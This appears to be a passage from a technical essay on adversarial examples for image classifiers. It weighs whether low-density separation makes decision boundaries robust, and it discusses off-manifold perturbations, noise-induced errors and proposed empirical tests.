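3. A small change to an ordinary photograph should therefore not alter the network's prediction.
4. For almost every photograph, some small change does alter it.

If the reasoning were sound, at least one of the first two statements would have to be false. The last statement is well established for ordinary networks, so the argument depends on whether low density at the boundary implies stable predictions.

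In a space with few dimensions, low-density separation often does make a classifier harder to attack. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) points out that the inputs open to attack are those near the boundary, so a boundary that crosses sparse regions exposes fewer of them. For the two Gaussians with a = 3, only about 0.09% of inputs are within 0.1 of the best boundary, compared with about 4% if the boundary ran through a class mean.

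A decision boundary in a low-density region can still be close to the data when there are directions that lead off the data. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, of which only the first varied, the boundary crossed the data axis in the middle of an empty gap, but untrained weights on the other 999 coordinates could leave it only 0.21 from either class.

The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the sparse space between the data and the boundary is wider than the perturbation in every direction, including directions that lead off the manifold. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes a common assumption that would help to supply this premise, namely that a learned function varies only along a manifold or when moving from one manifold to another. A classifier with this property would give those 999 coordinates zero weight.

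Ordinary training does not force a network to ignore directions normal to the data manifold. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class vary in nearly all 3,072 dimensions, which is hard to reconcile with the network ignoring those directions. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, treats density and the distance between classes as related but distinct properties.

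### When the true boundary is close too

A boundary near the data is not always a defect. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of images whose left halves contain random noise. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on these images learns to ignore the noise. An attacker who moves an image from the black class directly towards the boundary turns its right half grey, and then white. The image then belongs to the other class, so it is not an adversarial example.

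*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) analyses a case where the classes are very close together. Each class fills a high-dimensional half-ball, and the two flat faces are parallel, with an empty gap between them. The ideal boundary runs down the middle of the gap. In high dimensions, nearly all of a half-ball's volume is close to its flat face, so nearly all inputs are close to the boundary.

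Suppose the balls have a radius of 1 in 3,072 dimensions and the gap is 0.02 wide. Half of the inputs are then within about 0.022 of the boundary, although two inputs from the same class are typically about 1.4 apart. A change of length 0.1 towards the boundary can move practically any input across it. A random change of the same length almost never does, because it moves the input only about 0.002 towards or away from the boundary.

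Both classifiers put the boundary in an empty gap, and no other boundary would be safer. The attacks succeed because they are long enough to reach the other class.

Classes of photographs seem to be far enough apart that the true boundary need not pass close to the images, but the learned boundary does. The measured distances between CIFAR-10 classes are several times the largest perturbation that attacks are usually allowed. Theoretical work such as *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) assumes this kind of separation to guarantee that a robust classifier exists.

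### What each kind of error shows

Claim A is that the true class changes where inputs are rare. Claim B is that the learned boundary lies where inputs are rare. Claim C is that the learned boundary is far from the data.

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, observe that learned decision boundaries extend beyond the data manifold. An image may be far from the boundary along the manifold but much closer to it through the space outside. An attack that takes this shorter route changes the prediction in a region where the source produces almost no data. This is consistent with claims A and B but counts against claim C.

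An error on the manifold can count against claim B. Suppose a path of cat images leads from a correctly classified cat to a misclassified one, and p(x) stays above some threshold all the way. The prediction has to change somewhere on the path, so the decision boundary crosses the path where the density is above the threshold.

Without such a path, the evidence is weaker. If photographs of hairless cats formed a separate cluster, a network might classify them all as dogs. Its boundary could then run entirely through empty space, in line with claim B, but separate the hairless cats from other cats instead of from dogs.

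Neither kind of error is evidence about claim A unless the true class changes at the same place.

| Where the prediction changes | True class | Claim A | Claim B | Claim C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just off the manifold | Stays the same | Not tested | Consistent | Counts against |
| Among common inputs | Stays the same | Not tested | Counts against | Counts against |
| Among common inputs | Changes too | Counts against | Counts against | Counts against |

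The concentric spheres that Gilmer and colleagues studied belong in the second row. All points on a sphere are equally likely, and a path along the surface connects any two of them. Every error on a sphere therefore counts against claim B, but the error rate is below 1 in 10 million, so the violation directly affects very few inputs.

*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) concludes from a demonstration of this kind that adversarial examples need not lie in low-density regions. It describes this conclusion as seemingly at odds with work by Li, who detected attacks on MNIST by their low density. But the two results are compatible, because the demonstration shows where adversarial examples can exist, while Li's work shows where particular attacks found them.

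It is less certain how many adversarial examples for photographs belong in the first row. Serban and colleagues judged in 2018 that no study had enough evidence to show that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, and the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) reached the same conclusion. Paiton and colleagues have since measured 50 perpendicular directions, which suggests that many of these examples do lie off the manifold, provided it has only about 20 dimensions.

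### How blur changes the density

One objection is that "low density" has no fixed meaning just off a manifold. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) notes that if images lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, their density there can be infinite. Off the surface the density is zero, so any boundary would count as lying in a low-density region wherever it left the surface, even by a billionth of a pixel level.

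To get a finite density, the surface needs some thickness. Suppose that every image also contains Gaussian noise with spread s in each coordinate. Near a flat stretch of the manifold, a step of length r in a normal direction then multiplies the density by

exp(−r² / (2s²))

For a step of length 0.5, this is exp(−0.25/(2s²)).

A ratio of densities is hard to judge alone, because the noisy images differ enormously in density. With 3,050 normal directions, the squared length of an image's noise, divided by s², averages 3,050 and has a standard deviation of 78. Adding a step of 0.5 in a direction unrelated to the image's noise raises this scaled squared length by about 0.25/s². The last column shows how many noisy images would still have a lower density than a typical noisy image that has taken the step, if density varies little along the manifold.

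| Spread of the noise, s | Effect of the step on density | Noisy images with even lower density |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | × 0.14 | 48% |
| 8/255 | × exp(−127) | 0.08% |
| 1/255 | × exp(−8,128) | Practically none |

With s = 0.25, the altered image is ordinary. With s = 8/255, the source could still produce it despite the factor of exp(−127), because about 1 noisy image in 1,300 has a density that low. Only the smallest spread clearly puts the altered image outside the data. The same adversarial example can therefore count against claim B or be consistent with it, depending on s.

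Given this objection, anyone who calls a point sparse should state the amount of blur, s. Some values of s are still better than others, because s is supposed to describe the source. Noise with a spread of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, would visibly spoil a photograph, and CIFAR-10 images don't look like that. Rounding to 256 levels adds an error with a spread of about 0.3/255. If the source adds little noise beyond that, the crossing is in a sparse place. But camera noise and image compression also blur the data, by different amounts in different directions, so a single value of s describes the blur only roughly.

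### Errors in random noise

A second objection is that adversarial examples are not unique to regions without data, because networks also make errors on images with random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) showed how these errors are connected to adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

Suppose that the boundary is flat and at a distance d from an image. Gaussian noise of spread σ moves the image in all directions, but only its component towards the boundary matters, and that component has a spread of σ whatever the number of dimensions. The share of noisy copies that cross is therefore

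μ = Φ(−d/σ), so d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If σ is 0.1 and the network errs on 1% of the noisy copies, the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise itself typically has a length of 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the noisy copies are.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its boundaries were further away than predicted.

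On this evidence, we should expect a network that makes mistakes in noise to have a close boundary. For a flat boundary to be 0.5 away, the error rate at σ = 0.1 would have to be as low as about 3 in 10 million, and networks' error rates are far higher. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, and at σ = 0.15 it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

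They also give a bound that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a network misclassifies a fraction μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies, then at least half of the copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. But the bound doesn't limit how far the original photograph is from an error. A classifier that was right everywhere within 5.71 of a photograph and wrong everywhere beyond would misclassify about 1% of the copies at σ = 0.1. Most copies would be within 0.2 of an error, but the photograph itself would be 5.71 from the nearest error.

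For clean photographs, the connection therefore depends on the boundary being nearly flat, and there are exceptions. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise. For one ImageNet photograph, 0.1% of copies with noise of σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, that rate would put it at a distance of 0.246. An attack targeting that class succeeded at 0.189, but an attack that could produce any wrong class succeeded at 0.024.

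The objection is correct that random noise, and not just a deliberate attack, can take an image across the boundary. If the data source is redefined to include such noise, a network that errs on noisy images can violate claim B. If the source is clean photographs, those errors are further evidence against claim C but do not settle claim B. Errors on noisy images also help check defences. Several published defences that had only hidden the gradient from attackers did not improve performance on images with Gaussian noise.

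### Directions that carry evidence about the class

A third objection is that the directions researchers call off-manifold may contain information about the class. In the relabelling experiment, networks learned to classify ordinary photographs from adversarial perturbations alone, which suggests that the perturbations contained real evidence about the class. Haldar and colleagues define off-manifold directions as those in which the data vary little, and their example of birds and insects shows that such a direction can be essential for telling classes apart.

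In that example, the two groups' wing lengths overlap, while the beak coordinate is +0.1 for birds and −0.1 for insects. If lengths are evenly spread, a third of the birds have wings short enough for an insect. Lowering the beak coordinate of one of these birds by 0.2 turns it into an ordinary insect, so the new point is on the manifold and its true class has changed. For the other two thirds, the same change creates a creature with long wings and no beak, which the source never produces.

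A direction is therefore not off-manifold just because the data vary little along it. If the classes differ along that direction, the manifold has to include that difference. A perturbation is off-manifold only if the data source could not produce the altered input, which has to be checked for the input as a whole.

The argument against low-density separation fails even with this objection. A change smaller than 0.1 leaves a bird's beak coordinate positive, in the gap between +0.1 and −0.1 where there are no data. If the classifier's answer changes there, its boundary is in a low-density region but too close to the bird. The same is true for a direction that carries no evidence. The remedy differs, however, because a network can safely ignore an uninformative direction but loses accuracy if it ignores the beak.

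### Inputs that the source does not produce

The last, practical objection is that someone who relies on a classifier needs the right answer for any image it is given, whether or not the training source would have produced that image. Ford and colleagues give examples that involve no attacker. One network trained on noisy ImageNet images was 57% accurate on photographs with the strongest Gaussian noise, but only 10% accurate on versions saved as JPEG files. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate on images with severely altered contrast, compared with 85% for an ordinary network.

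These failures matter, but they are not evidence that the training source lacks gaps between classes. Low-density separation is a statement about p(x), whereas a classifier in use receives inputs from another distribution, q(x), which may include fog, compression and deliberate attacks. Claims A and B can each be restated for q(x). If an attacker uses knowledge of the network to supply inputs just across its boundary, q(x) is high at the boundary, and claim B is false for q(x) even if it is true for p(x). Training on p(x) alone does not protect against this.

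A classifier could also abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. Malinin and Gales trained networks to report high uncertainty on images from outside the training source, and suggest using a second dataset, such as CIFAR-100, to supply these images. An attack then has to change the prediction without raising the reported uncertainty. They found such attacks very hard to construct, though stronger attacks have defeated many earlier detectors. Even a perfect detector would only partly answer the objection, because someone who submits a clear photograph of a cat wants the correct label rather than a warning that the image is unusual.

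### Tests for each claim

Claim C is the easiest to test. Researchers routinely use strong attacks to measure how close the boundary is, which does not require knowing the manifold.

Testing Claim B requires knowing where inputs are common, which researchers can know if they create the data. On a known manifold, they can search for places where the decision boundary crosses it and separately measure the shortest distance to the boundary in the normal directions. Gilmer and colleagues searched the manifold in this way for the spheres, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell varied the number of normal directions around circles and flat sheets. Xiao and colleagues derived on-manifold attacks mathematically for mixtures of Gaussians. For photographs, they could only approximate the manifold, and they relied on a generative model rather than human judgement to keep the class the same.

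For real photographs, claim B could be tested along a path within a class, such as a video of a cat turning its head. Every frame is a real image of a cat, so each change in the classifier's prediction means that the video has crossed the learned boundary on the manifold. Blending the first and last frames would not produce such a path, because the images in between would be double exposures.

Ordinary test errors also cause crossings, so the number of crossings should be compared with the number that the clean error rate predicts. If a network errs on 5% of images and the video is as varied as 20 unrelated photographs, the chance of at least one error is 64%. Xiao and colleagues' generative attack is similar in part, but it searches around a single image rather than along a path between two.

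A test of claim A has to find where the true class changes, which requires human labels. Researchers could generate a series of images that changes gradually from one class to another, ask people to label each image, and estimate how often the source produces images like those where the answers change. People should be able to answer "neither", because otherwise they would have to draw a boundary somewhere even if the middle images showed nothing recognisable.

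French and colleagues in effect ran this test for semantic segmentation, using real patches that already had labels, and claim A failed. For whole photographs, CIFAR-10H has human labels for images the source produced, but not for a series of images that leads from one class to another.
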